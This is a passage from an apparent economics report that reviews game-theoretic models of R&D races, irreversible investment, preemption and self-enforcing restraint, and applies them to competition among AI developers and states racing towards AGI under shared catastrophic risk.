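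A breakthrough by one firm lowers total spending by about a fifth, and a second breakthrough that brings the firms level raises it more than fourfold. In theory, either firm could speed up or slow down after the first breakthrough. When Grossman and Shapiro simulated the race over a wide range of costs and prizes, the new leader usually sped up while the other firm slowed down. They never saw the trailing firm speed up, although they constructed a special case in which it would. The trailing firm was most likely to quit when fixed costs were high or the prize was small.

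They also considered what happens if the leader shares its first-stage result for a fee. The follower saves the cost of repeating the work, and a follower that would have quit stays in the race. But sharing also puts both firms straight into the most intense phase. In the example above, with a prize of 100, sharing would lower their joint expected profit from 70 to 67. Sharing is more attractive to the firms when they are impatient for the result, because two laboratories working at once will probably finish sooner.

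### When nobody knows whether the method works

In the models so far, the firms know that the discovery is possible. If they don't, each month without success gives them more reason to doubt it, and both may give up on a method that would have worked. This changes the effect of the simplest kind of predictability, which is knowing whether the investment will pay off at all.

Consider two firms that believe a method has an 80 per cent chance of working. If it does, each firm makes the discovery at a rate of 0.5 a year. The first to succeed wins 100, and each pays 20 for every year it works. They don't discount the future, and a firm that quits cannot return. This is a simple case of the model in *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019), which studies races between established firms and newcomers.

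A firm should stay as long as its expected gain over the next moment covers its cost. If p is its current belief that the method works, it should stay while p × 0.5 × 100 ≥ 20 and quit when p falls to 0.4. The odds that the method works start at 4 to 1. If it works, the chance that neither firm has succeeded by year t is e^(−t), because their combined rate is 1 a year. If it doesn't work, that chance is 1. After t years without success, the odds are therefore 4 × e^(−t). They reach the quitting point of 0.4/0.6, or 2 to 3, when e^(−t) = 1/6, after 1.79 years.

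If the method works, the chance that one of them succeeds in that time is 5/6, so the overall chance of success is 0.8 × 5/6, or 67 per cent. The firms work for 0.83 years on average if the method works and for the full 1.79 years if it doesn't. Together they spend 40 a year, so their average total spending is 40 × (0.8 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 1.79), or about 41.

Now suppose the firms learn beforehand whether the method works. If it does, they keep going until one succeeds, which takes a year on average and costs 40. If it doesn't, they spend nothing. Average spending falls to 32 and the chance of success rises to 80 per cent. On average, the firms save the 14 they would have spent on a method that doesn't work, and spend about 5 more persisting with one that does. Their combined expected profit rises from about 26 to 48.

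The saving depends on the firms having been fairly optimistic to begin with:

| Initial chance that the method works | Time before both quit | Average total spending without a forecast | Average total spending with a forecast | Chance of success without a forecast | Chance of success with a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.79 years | 41 | 32 | 67% | 80% |
| 50% | 0.41 years | 15 | 20 | 17% | 50% |
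| 30% | They never start | 0 | 12 | 0% | 30% |

With these costs and this prize, the forecast lowers average spending if the initial chance of success is above about 56 per cent and raises it if the chance is lower. In every row, the forecast makes success more likely. Advance knowledge can therefore reduce waste on a technology that most developers already expect to succeed, but it can also start a race for one they would otherwise have left alone.

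However, more spending is not necessarily overinvestment. Awaya and Krishna show that when two equal firms share the same beliefs, both stay in the race exactly as long as would maximise their joint profit. The waste in the 80 per cent case comes from ignorance, and even a single owner of both firms would have needed better information to avoid it.

That result depends on each firm working at a fixed pace. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) lets firms choose how hard to work. As time passes without a discovery, the firms become more pessimistic, cut their investment and may leave. At any given level of optimism, each firm tends to work harder when it has more rivals. But several firms failing at once is worse news than one firm failing, so optimism also fades faster. More rivals can therefore make research more intense at some times and less intense at others.

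### What firms learn from their rivals

A rival's progress can encourage a trailing firm as well as discourage it. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) studies firms that do not know how hard the research is. When one firm completes an intermediate stage, the other is further behind and less likely to win, but it also learns that the project may be easier than it feared.

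A rival's breakthrough can discourage or encourage a trailing firm, depending on how confident the firm already was that the breakthrough was possible. Suppose two firms compete in a two-stage race for a prize of 200. Each pays 20 a year and has a success rate of 0.5 a year in each stage, but the first stage may turn out to be impossible. While both firms are working on the first stage, a firm that is certain it is possible expects a profit of 50. If its rival completes the stage first, that falls to 20. For a firm that is about to give up, the rival's success raises expected profit from zero to 20, because it shows that the first stage is possible.

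A doubtful firm can benefit from a rival's breakthrough only if it hears about it. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018), firms can hide a first-stage success. Disclosing it earns a reward but also lets the rival start on the second stage. In equilibrium, a firm discloses an early success but conceals a later one, hoping that its rival will soon give up, so a late breakthrough no longer encourages the rival. A firm that goes long enough without a success quits. When the first stage is probably possible but costly, two firms can be less likely than one to complete the project, because each quits too soon for fear that the other is secretly ahead.

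A firm's exit also reveals information, which can put the better-informed firm at a disadvantage. In Awaya and Krishna's model, an established firm has more accurate private information than a startup about whether a method works. If that information is unfavourable, the established firm leaves early because the startup's information is too inaccurate to be worth waiting for. The startup sees this and becomes less optimistic, but carries on alone if its own information is favourable enough. The startup therefore wins more often than the established firm. This equilibrium involves more research and a higher chance of success than a plan that pools both firms' information to maximise joint profit. The established firm is still better off with accurate information than without it, and if firms cannot see each other leave, it earns more than the startup.

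A weaker firm may even have a reason to make its rival pessimistic. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) models two firms choosing between an established method and a new one that may not work. If the firms are equally good at using the new method, they abandon it when a joint owner would want them to. But if one is better at it and the winner takes most of the reward, the weaker firm persists too long, because its failures are evidence against the method and lead the stronger firm to abandon it sooner. If both firms already knew whether the new method worked, failures would provide no new information about it and this motive would disappear.

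### Trailing rivals who gamble with safety

In all these models, the worst a trailing firm can do is waste money. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rivals who can also cause a shared disaster, and its conclusion about trailing rivals is less reassuring. Two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully. Their knowledge grows over time, partly by luck. In each period they can wait, use the most powerful version they know how to build, or use a weaker version that they understand better. The payoffs are equivalent to those in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so higher enmity again makes losing worse.

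A state that has fallen behind has fewer safe options. In one illustration, using a version at the limit of a state's knowledge carries an 11 per cent risk of disaster, while using a version one level below that limit carries a 1 per cent risk. The lagging state's only usable version is at its limit. After catching up, it could use an equally capable version at the 1 per cent risk.

If enmity is high and the crude version has a good chance of working, the laggard gambles on it straight away, and the overall risk falls if the laggard catches up. If enmity is moderate or the crude version is too weak to win with, the laggard waits, and the overall risk rises if it catches up. The leader may also take more risk to end the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster.

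Armstrong and colleagues found that a race with public capabilities is most dangerous when the top two teams are level. Stafford and colleagues reach a different answer because the rivals in their model can wait and learn to use the same technology more safely. A state that is level with its rival has more reason to wait, since it has a fair chance of being first to a version that is both safe and effective. When they extend the model to three states, a race with two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either a three-way tie or a race with one leader and two laggards.

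They also show that making the technology safer can raise the total risk. If the most powerful version becomes somewhat less dangerous, states that had settled for a weaker one may switch to it.

No state drops out in this model, partly because staying in the race carries no penalty. States also cannot spend more to learn faster. The model therefore does not contradict the prediction that a trailing firm quits, and it applies to rivals for whom the burden of continuing is small compared with the harm of losing. That describes hostile governments better than companies that answer to investors.

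### Which assumptions fit AI

Preemption by a tiny head start requires a market in which only one firm can profit. AI developers sell their models while they compete, so a company in second or third place can still earn revenue. If two developers can both expect a profit from finishing the race, the argument that the trailing firm will drop out does not apply. It applies better to a race for a single prize, such as a decisive military advantage, or to a future in which training costs so much that the market can support only one developer at the frontier.

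The argument also holds only if the follower cannot overturn the lead. AI developers struggle to keep what they learn to themselves, because methods spread through publications, staff who change employers and openly released models. The companies that followed GPT-3 with similar models did not have to repeat all of OpenAI's research. Each new training method also works like a new stage of the race, which a follower may reach first. Because several developers are close together and can overtake one another, Grossman and Shapiro's model and the version of Harris and Vickers's model that includes luck fit better than a model in which the follower gives up immediately. Both predict the greatest effort when rivals are level.

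Scaling laws can both discourage and encourage trailing developers. By reducing the role of luck, they make a developer with a large and lasting advantage in chips harder to overtake, which could discourage rivals. They also give followers reason to expect a known method to keep working, which is the encouragement that Choi described. The encouragement is likely to be stronger while followers can still raise the money for comparable compute, and the discouragement will likely dominate once they cannot.

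Detection lags fall between the extremes. Outsiders can see data centres and released models, but a developer can make progress for months inside a training run or with an unpublished method, so followers have room to catch up unseen. Leaving the race is also less final than in most of the theoretical models, since a company that stops training frontier models could return by buying compute and hiring researchers, though it would be further behind.

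AI developers pay heavily to stay in the race, unlike the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Stafford and colleagues note that if continuing became expensive enough, a state might use a risky technology early just to end the competition, but they expect this to be rare between governments. A company close behind the leader and short of money would face a similar choice between leaving the race and releasing a powerful model before it is safe.

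## Theory: when to make an irreversible investment

Rivals in a race decide how hard to work, whether to stay in, and when to commit money they cannot get back, such as the cost of a large training run or a data centre. Waiting can give them information that prevents a mistake, but it can also let a rival go first. A better forecast affects both the benefit and the risk of waiting.

### Why a lone investor waits

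Suppose a project costs 100, and within a year its value will settle at either 160 or 60, with equal odds. Investing today brings an expected profit of 110 − 100 = 10. An investor who waits will invest only if the value turns out to be 160, which gives an even chance of a profit of 60, or an expected profit of 30. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that is worth about 27 today. The investor therefore does better by waiting, even though investing now is profitable on average, because waiting avoids a possible loss of 40.

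If the two possible values were 120 and 100, investing today would still bring 10 on average, but waiting would bring a one-in-two chance of 20, worth 9 after discounting. The investor should therefore invest now. A forecast that narrows the range of outcomes can thus bring an investment forward.

The argument applies when an investor can postpone an investment but cannot undo it. Pindyck, in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that most business investments are like this. The value of waiting can be large. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under quite ordinary assumptions a lone investor may do best to wait until a project is worth twice what it costs.

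The source of the information also matters. In work on projects with uncertain costs, Pindyck separates technical uncertainty, which shrinks only as the work proceeds, from uncertainty about outside conditions such as the price of materials, and finds that they affect investment very differently. Technical uncertainty can be a reason to begin rather than wait, because the investor learns by starting and can stop after bad news. Suppose a first stage costs 10 and reveals whether finishing the project, for another 90, will bring 160 or 20, with equal probability. Committing to the whole project would lose 10 on average, but starting with the option to stop would gain −10 + ½ × (160 − 90) = 25 on average.

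A series of small training runs works in the same way. A developer may still have reason to wait to see what customers will pay or what chips will cost, because scaling laws don't predict either of these.

### How fear of being second removes the delay

Suppose a rival has probability p of taking the first project, the one worth 160 or 60, during the year of waiting. Waiting is then worth 27 × (1 − p), which is more than investing today is worth if p is below about 63 per cent. But the rival faces the same choice, so p depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

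Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) worked out the consequences of this in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*. Suppose two firms can each adopt a technology whose cost falls every year. The first adopter's profit, in today's money, is 5 if it adopts in year 2, 12 in year 3, 18 in year 4 and 20 in year 5, and declines after that. The second adopter earns 12 regardless of when the first adopts.

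A firm that didn't have to worry about its rival moving first would lead in year 5. But if one firm plans to do that, the other can move in year 4 and earn 18 instead of 12. The first firm would then rather move slightly earlier still, and so on back to year 3, when a firm earns as much by following as by leading. Neither firm moves in year 2, because it would earn 5 by leading and 12 by following. The first mover therefore invests in year 3, even though leading would be most profitable in year 5. Economists call this rent equalisation, because competition to be first uses up the advantage of being first. Together the two firms earn 24 instead of 32.

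Fudenberg and Tirole show that the threat of preemption equalises profits between two firms, but not in general among three or more. They also find that if the gain from moving first is small, both firms may adopt late and at the same time.

### How much delay survives

In that example, the firms know exactly what the technology will earn. *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption* (Mason and Weeds, 2009) combines the fear of preemption with the value of waiting. Each of two firms can invest once, at a cost of K. The first to invest earns θ a year while it is alone, and θ drifts up and down at random. Once both have invested, the leader earns (1 + δL)θ and the follower earns (1 + δF)θ. If each then earns half of what a sole investor would, both δL and δF are −0.5.

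Each firm chooses a trigger, which is the level of θ at which it will invest. If a sole investor never considered waiting, it would invest as soon as θ reached K(r − μ), where r is the discount rate and μ the expected growth of θ. Call this break-even. A lone investor that does consider waiting has a higher trigger:

β/(β − 1) × K(r − μ)

where β = ½ − μ/σ² + √((½ − μ/σ²)² + 2r/σ²)

The volatility σ is roughly the size of a typical yearly percentage change in θ. As σ rises, β falls towards 1 and the lone investor's trigger grows without limit. Once the leader has invested, no rival can invest before the follower, so the follower behaves like a lone investor with a smaller income. Its trigger is the lone investor's divided by 1 + δF.

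Rent equalisation sets the leader's trigger. Writing M for break-even, P for the leader's trigger and F for the follower's, the condition is

(P − M)/M = 1/(β − 1) × (1 + δF − βδL)/(1 + δF) × (P/F)^β

With no expected growth, a discount rate of 8 per cent and incomes that halve once both firms have invested, the triggers are as follows, in multiples of break-even:

| Volatility | Lone investor | Leader facing preemption | Follower |
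|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.62 | 1.66 | 5.24 |
| 20% | 1.64 | 1.16 | 3.28 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.02 | 2.57 |

Cutting volatility from 40 to 10 per cent lowers the income needed to trigger investment by about half for the lone investor and by 38 per cent for the leader. The leader's trigger falls less because, at 40 per cent volatility, competition had already removed about three-fifths of the margin above break-even that the lone investor requires. Predictability and rivalry are partly substitutes here, since either alone can bring the trigger close to break-even.

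A lasting advantage for the leader strengthens the effect of competition. If the leader keeps three-quarters of its income instead of half after the follower enters, its trigger is 1.31 at 40 per cent volatility and 1.01 at 10 per cent. Mason and Weeds prove that, however volatile the income becomes, such a leader's trigger cannot exceed M/(δL − δF), which is four times break-even here.

A lower trigger means earlier investment along any given path of income, but less volatile income also takes longer to climb. If income starts at 90 per cent of break-even, a fall in volatility from 40 to 10 per cent raises the leader's chance of investing within five years from about 35 to 53 per cent, but lowers the lone investor's chance from 13 to 9 per cent. If income starts at half of break-even, the same fall makes the leader less likely to invest too, because a steady income will probably stay too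 low to justify investing.

More uncertainty can even make the leader invest sooner, though only if the follower's entry helps it, as when a second seller draws customers to a new kind of product. In that case δL is positive. Mason and Weeds show that the leader's trigger falls as volatility rises if 1 + β ln(1 + δF) is negative and δL is at least

(1 + δF) ln(1 + δF) / (1 + β ln(1 + δF))

When the follower's entry benefits the leader, greater volatility can make leading attractive earlier, because it raises the value to the leader of that expected entry by more than it raises the value of being the follower. The effect is tiny in their example, where the follower's entry raises the leader's income by a fifth and the follower earns half of what a sole investor would. The leader's trigger falls to about 0.4 per cent below break-even at a volatility of around 11 per cent, then rises as volatility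 increases further. When the follower's entry harms the leader, as it does among AI developers selling similar models, greater volatility never lowers the trigger.

### When both rivals hold back

Competition can also lengthen the wait. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds 2000) models two firms competing for a patent whose value fluctuates. As in Loury's model, a firm pays once for a constant chance of success, and the winner gets everything. A firm that starts second has the same chance as its rival from then on, unless the rival has already made the discovery.

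In this model, once one firm has started, the other could lose the patent by waiting, so it joins sooner than it otherwise would. A firm considering going first knows it will therefore have little time alone. If that time is worth too little, both firms may prefer to wait until the patent is valuable enough for them to start together. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until someone breaks away near the end.

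A worked case shows how volatility matters. Let research cost each firm 100 and succeed at a rate of 20 per cent a year, with the same 8 per cent discount rate and no expected growth in the patent's value. The firms then begin research when the patent reaches these values:

| Who is deciding | At 60% volatility | At 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| A lone firm | 560 | 367 |
| Two firms planning together | 591, then 1,836 | 371, then 1,425 |
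| Two rivals, one preempting the other | 213, then 524 | 173, then 407 |
| Two rivals that wait and start together | 960 | Not stable |

At 60 per cent volatility, the rivals can both wait until the patent is worth 960, well beyond the point at which a lone firm would invest. Preemption is also an equilibrium, but both firms do better by waiting. At 40 per cent, waiting together is no longer stable because a firm gains by investing first. If the rivals had been waiting, the fall in volatility would lower the patent value at which the first firm invests from 960 to 173. If they had already been preempting each other, that value would fall only from 213 to 173.

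Two rival firms earn the highest joint profit when one starts its research project first and the other follows much later. If the firms try to preempt each other, both projects start earlier than this. If they both wait, the first project starts too late and the second too early, so a long period without investment ends in a burst of spending.

Weeds finds numerically that joint waiting is more likely when the patent's value is volatile and less likely when research succeeds quickly, because a firm may then finish before its rival can respond. Mason and Weeds find something similar. In one of their examples, joint waiting is possible only when volatility exceeds about 34 per cent. With the halved incomes used above, it is impossible at any volatility.

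This is one way predictable returns could suddenly start an AI race, rather than slightly speed one up. A scaling law that made both the value of a model and the time needed to build it more certain would weaken the two conditions that support joint waiting. But the theory applies only to rivals that have not yet begun investing. Companies that already train large models every year are no longer waiting, so the preemption row of the table is the better guide for them.

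### A catastrophe that every rival would share

An investor in these models can lose only what it has paid. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks what happens when a mistake would ruin everyone. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. Deployment costs I, and with probability p the system is safe and worth V. The follower gets a share S of that value and the leader gets the rest. If the system is unsafe, each state suffers a harm of D. Their expected payoffs are

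Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected harm, (1 − p)D, is in both lines, so it cancels when the two are set equal. By rent equalisation, a state deploys once V reaches

I / ((1 − 2S)p)

and D plays no part. But the leader's own expected payoff is positive only if V exceeds (I + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − S)p), which rises with D. Between the two values lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", where a state deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. A greater catastrophe makes the region wider and leaves the moment of deployment where it was.

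Suppose deployment costs 10, is 90 per cent likely to be safe, and would harm each state by 200 if unsafe. When the winner takes everything, a state deploys once V reaches 11.1, but the leader does not break even until V reaches 33.3. Deployment is worthwhile for the two states together only when V exceeds 55.6, because both suffer the harm. When V is between 11.1 and 55.6, they deploy at a joint loss, even without counting the harm to other countries.

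Tan concludes that a limited disaster would not slow the race merely by convincing both states that a larger one would be terrible. It could even speed the race up. If a state believes, rightly or wrongly, that its own deployment would be safer than its rival's, the harm no longer cancels out, and a larger D becomes a reason to go first. In the example, a state that puts its own chance of safe deployment at 90 per cent and its rival's at 85 per cent would deploy even if AGI itself brought no gains.

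### What the result depends on

Tan stresses that AGI is a winner-takes-all prize. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the argument is that the loser's position would be fatal. Varying the follower's share shows how much depends on this. The costs and chances are as before, and the last column repeats the calculation with a harm of 1,000:

| Follower's share | V at which a state deploys | V at which the leader breaks even, harm of 200 | V at which the leader breaks even, harm of 1,000 |
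|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 122.2 |
| 20% | 18.5 | 41.7 | 152.8 |
| 40% | 55.6 | 55.6 | 203.7 |
| 50% | Never deploys first | 66.7 | 244.4 |

Sharing the prize raises the value at which a state deploys, but it also raises the leader's break-even point, because the leader keeps less. The range between these two values therefore widens at first, and closes only at a share of 40 per cent if the harm is 200 and about 48 per cent if it is 1,000. The range in which the two states deploy at a joint loss shrinks steadily and closes at the same shares, because sharing does not change their combined payoff. The size of the problem therefore depends on how much the winner takes, but D still cancels out at every share, as the second column shows.

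The cancellation comes from a different assumption, which is that if one state holds back, the other will deploy at once and with the same chance of disaster. Waiting then saves nobody. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q, and that otherwise neither does and both get zero. With a winner-takes-all prize, a state then deploys once V reaches

(I + (1 − q)(1 − p)D) / p

This is 11.1 at q = 1, as before, and rises to 13.3 at q = 0.9, 22.2 at q = 0.5 and 33.3 at q = 0. With a harm of 1,000 it is 66.7 at q = 0.5, so a worse catastrophe does deter a state that is quite unsure whether its rival will go ahead. Tan defends the assumption because the race is already under way and a rival's acceleration is the default. By contrast, when Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down in response to each other, a high enough shared risk makes racing unsustainable.

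How close q is to 1 depends partly on forecasts. If both states are certain that V will soon pass the leader's break-even point, each expects someone to deploy at that point and wants to deploy slightly earlier. Repeating this reasoning moves deployment back to 11.1, just as it moved adoption back to year 3 in the adoption example. If V may never reach the break-even point, holding back might mean that nobody deploys. Confidence that capabilities will keep growing in value therefore strengthens the incentive to preempt, even among rivals who dread the result.

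Tan's calculation cannot measure that effect. V fluctuates at random in the model, but volatility drops out of every threshold because each one compares payoffs at a single moment. Comparing payoffs this way also leaves out much of the reason to wait. In the model, p rises with time spent on safety research, with p = 1 − e^(−λt). If λ is 0.5 a year and p has reached 90 per cent, another year of joint delay cuts the expected harm to each state from 20 to about 12. A full model of timing would weigh that gain against the chance that the rival does not wait.

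### Changing the payoffs

Tan proposes, as one remedy, a penalty that only the leader pays, so that the harm no longer cancels. Developers would post capital before deployment and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the penalty must be 2D, twice the harm to each state (400 in the example), to delay deployment until the two states would jointly gain from it. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so the proposal is aimed mainly at accidents that the world would survive.

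The required deposit is smaller than the formula implies. The formula applies the penalty only when the system proves unsafe, which happens one time in ten, but under the scheme as described, any uncertified deployment forfeits the deposit. A penalty that is certain need only equal the expected harm to both states, 2(1 − p)D, which in the example is 40, a tenth of the formula's figure.

The other remedy is a windfall clause, under which the winner shares its gains. Unlike a penalty, it reduces the fear of coming second. This matters because a state that expects to lose its sovereignty if it comes second may accept almost any penalty to avoid that outcome. However, the required share approaches one half as the harm grows, and a winner with overwhelming power would have little reason to keep its promise.

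Tan also argues that the effect of monitoring depends on how close a rival is to deploying. A state with proof that its rival is years from being able to deploy can wait and work on safety, but if the rival is shown to be nearly ready, the state may deploy an unsafe system first. Being able to predict a rival's position is therefore helpful early in the race and dangerous near its end, unless the prize is shared.

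### Uncertainty about value and uncertainty about danger

An investor can protect itself by waiting to learn what a project is worth, but when the uncertainty is about whether a technology is dangerous, waiting protects it only if its rivals wait too.

Suppose a system would earn 30 for the first developer to deploy it if it is safe, but there is a 20 per cent chance that it is dangerous and would make each of two developers lose 200. A year of testing would show whether it is safe. A lone developer would expect 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 200 = −16 from deploying now and 0.8 × 30 = 24 from testing first. But if a rival is certain to deploy today, a developer that tests first earns nothing and still expects to lose 40, while one that deploys before the rival expects to lose only 16. The test results would be as accurate as they were for the lone developer, but they would arrive too late to use. If both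 developers test first and are equally likely to earn the 30, each expects 12, and neither gains by deploying early.

Scaling laws reduce uncertainty about value more than uncertainty about danger, because they predict average performance better than they predict any particular ability. Better predictions of average performance remove a reason to wait that applies even to a developer without rivals, but they leave in place the reason to wait that depends on rivals.

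Forecasting danger would have a different effect. If both developers in the example could learn today whether the system was dangerous, they would deploy it only if it was safe, and racing would do no harm. But the forecast would need to be close to certain. In Tan's model, when a state learns that the chance of disaster is 50 per cent rather than 10, the value at which it deploys rises only from 11.1 to 20, because the expected harm still cancels out of its decision and only the lower chance of a prize affects it. The value at which deployment would benefit the two states together rises from 55.6 to 420.

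## Theory: can rivals hold back together?

Rivals who would all be safer if they waited can promise each other to wait. If nobody can enforce the promise, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each rival must do better by keeping it than by breaking it.

### A dilemma that can become a coordination problem

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the US research organisation RAND, models the race as a single choice for each of two countries: develop AGI at an ordinary pace or an accelerated one. In the model, one country is certain to get there first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger.

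A country that accelerates while its rival does not gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and the slower country has a 30 per cent chance of being first. The gain is then 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off by 10 if neither did. If c is 25, they face a coordination game, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. This game has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both accelerate.

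The second equilibrium remains no matter how large c becomes. If its rival is accelerating, a country bears c whatever it does, so it still gains 16 by accelerating too. Greater danger can make restraint stable once both sides are holding back, but it cannot by itself end a race that each side expects the other to continue.

Restraint is easier to sustain when countries can respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues also let them choose again in each round, with a probability p that AGI does not arrive in that round. Suppose each country holds back until it sees the other accelerate, and then accelerates for good. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Leaving aside any profits earned along the way, cheating gives a country an advantage only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, so restraint holds if

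c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

With c at 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if they choose only once. If they choose repeatedly, they can hold back as long as AGI has less than a 62.5 per cent chance of arriving in any one round. A round lasts as long as a breach goes unanswered, so quicker detection makes cheating less attractive. In this model, acceleration affects which country gets AGI first but not when it arrives.

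### When rivals see only a noisy signal

Rivals can rarely observe each other's choices directly. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, gave the classic account of how a cartel can police itself anyway. Its members agree to limit output to keep the price high. As Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) describe the setting, each firm's output is private but the market price is public. A low price might mean that someone has produced too much, or only that demand was weak. Clarke (1983) credits the economist George Stigler with the point that apparent cheating may be only an unusual observation.

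The cartel's members therefore limit output while the price stays above an agreed level. If the price falls below that level, they all compete freely for several periods and then return to the agreement.

Suppose each of two firms earns 10 per period when both limit output, 4 per period during a price war, and 14 in a period when it alone cheats. Each period of delay reduces the value of a profit by 5 per cent. The price is low 10 per cent of the time if neither firm cheats and 50 per cent of the time if one does. A price war must last three periods to make cheating unprofitable, so the firms spend about 23 per cent of their time in price wars even if neither ever cheats. They must respond to a low price even when each correctly believes the other is honest, because ignoring low prices would encourage cheating.

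A clearer signal reduces this waste. If cheating led to a low price 90 per cent of the time, a one-period price war would be enough to deter cheating, and the firms would be at war only 9 per cent of the time. A cartel can survive such interruptions, but rivals who respond to a false alarm by racing towards a dangerous technology may not be able to return to their agreement.

### Stopping for good

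A breach is harder to mistake in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, where each of two firms chooses only when to stop for good. Both develop the technology at the same fixed speed, and each firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. The risk of disaster lasts until both have stopped, but a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built.

A firm deciding whether to continue compares two rates. Another month of development would raise all its future profits by some percentage, but would also carry some chance of destroying them. If its rival has stopped, it should stop once

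proportional gain in profit from further development = rate of disaster

For two firms that are level, this equation gives the point at which each can stop, knowing that its rival will stop too. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium goes past this point. Every equilibrium goes at least as far as a firm would if its rival had never left the starting point.

The ceiling can still be very dangerous. In one of their examples, market shares depend on the gap between the firms through a logistic curve, and γ measures how sensitive the shares are to that gap. Disaster arrives at a rate of 0.2 × e^(0.4t) at time t, and two evenly matched firms reach the ceiling when that rate equals 0.3 + γ/2. With γ = 1, this happens at t = 3.47, by which time there is a 78 per cent chance that disaster has struck. If the firms could commit to a common stopping point, they would choose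 t = 1.01, when the chance is 22 per cent. They would stop earlier because the customers each firm gains by advancing cancel out when both advance together.

Before the ceiling, a firm still profits by continuing after its rival has stopped, so if one of two evenly matched firms stops early, it cannot count on the other to stop too. In this example, the race does not end before about t = 1.91 in any equilibrium, and by then the risk is already 44 per cent. Self-enforcing restraint can therefore come much later than the firms would like.

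Now suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Until then, the rival loses business and remains exposed to disaster.

The delay may have to be surprisingly long before endless racing becomes an equilibrium. In another example, taking the unit of time as a year, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 a year and its rival's progress lowers it at 0.25. The discount rate is 0.1 and disaster arrives at a rate of 1 a year. Racing forever stops being an equilibrium once the average delay is under

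(1 − 0.5 + 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 15 years

With a 15-year average delay, the rival has only about a 6 per cent chance of noticing before a disaster. Stopping is still worth the risk, because if both firms stop in time, each keeps future profits worth 8.5 times what it could expect from racing.

When detection is faster than this, the race eventually ends in every equilibrium of the example. But each firm would rather stop second, because it could then advance a little further while its rival stood still. Fudenberg and Koh show that, with fast enough detection, firms overshoot the ceiling on average by at most an amount roughly proportional to the detection delay.

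### Why faster detection can hurt before it helps

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh then add a chance that the rival is a firm that never stops. They define trust as a firm's belief that its rival is not such a firm.

In the model, the equilibria depend on the level of trust. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race until disaster. When it is intermediate, two sensible firms can stop together at an agreed moment, but racing is also an equilibrium because neither would stop first. When trust is high, a firm is willing to stop first if its rival seems too likely to hold out, so endless racing between two sensible firms becomes unlikely, though not always impossible.

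Their formulas give these boundaries for the same example:

| Average delay in detection | Every equilibrium is a race to disaster if trust is below | A firm is willing to stop first if trust is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| None | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Two firms whose trust is 8 per cent can agree to stop together if the delay is four years. If the delay is one or two years, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At six months, restraint becomes possible again, and a firm is willing to go first.

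When two firms agree to stop together, each is tempted to carry on until it has seen the other stop. If confirming a stop takes four years on average, disaster will probably come first, so a firm does better to stop as agreed. If it takes two years, waiting for proof is worth the risk, so both firms wait and the agreement collapses. If it takes six months, a sensible rival will probably notice a stop in time, so a firm no longer needs its rival to stop at the same moment.

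The trust needed is low in every row because disaster is close and racing offers little reward. A technology with a larger reward or a smaller risk would require more trust, so the order of the rows is more informative than the percentages.

The results also depend on firms being safe once they stop. If existing systems remain dangerous, a firm considers only the risk that further development would add. Fudenberg and Koh show that in that case a severe but constant danger cannot stop the race, and that raising the danger by the same amount at every stage prolongs it, because firms have less left to lose. If firms can resume development, the ceiling no longer holds. The threat of a rival restarting could lead firms to stop earlier or to race past the ceiling.

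### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows firms to change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at top speed with pacing, which means staying level with safety knowledge.

Let α be the rate at which a firm's own top-speed progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and r the discount rate. If the rate of disaster is a constant λ whenever development is ahead of safety, two firms that start level with it can each expect these totals, in multiples of their current annual profit:

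Both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

The firms do better by slowing down together than by racing when λ, the danger of racing, is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth they give up by slowing down.

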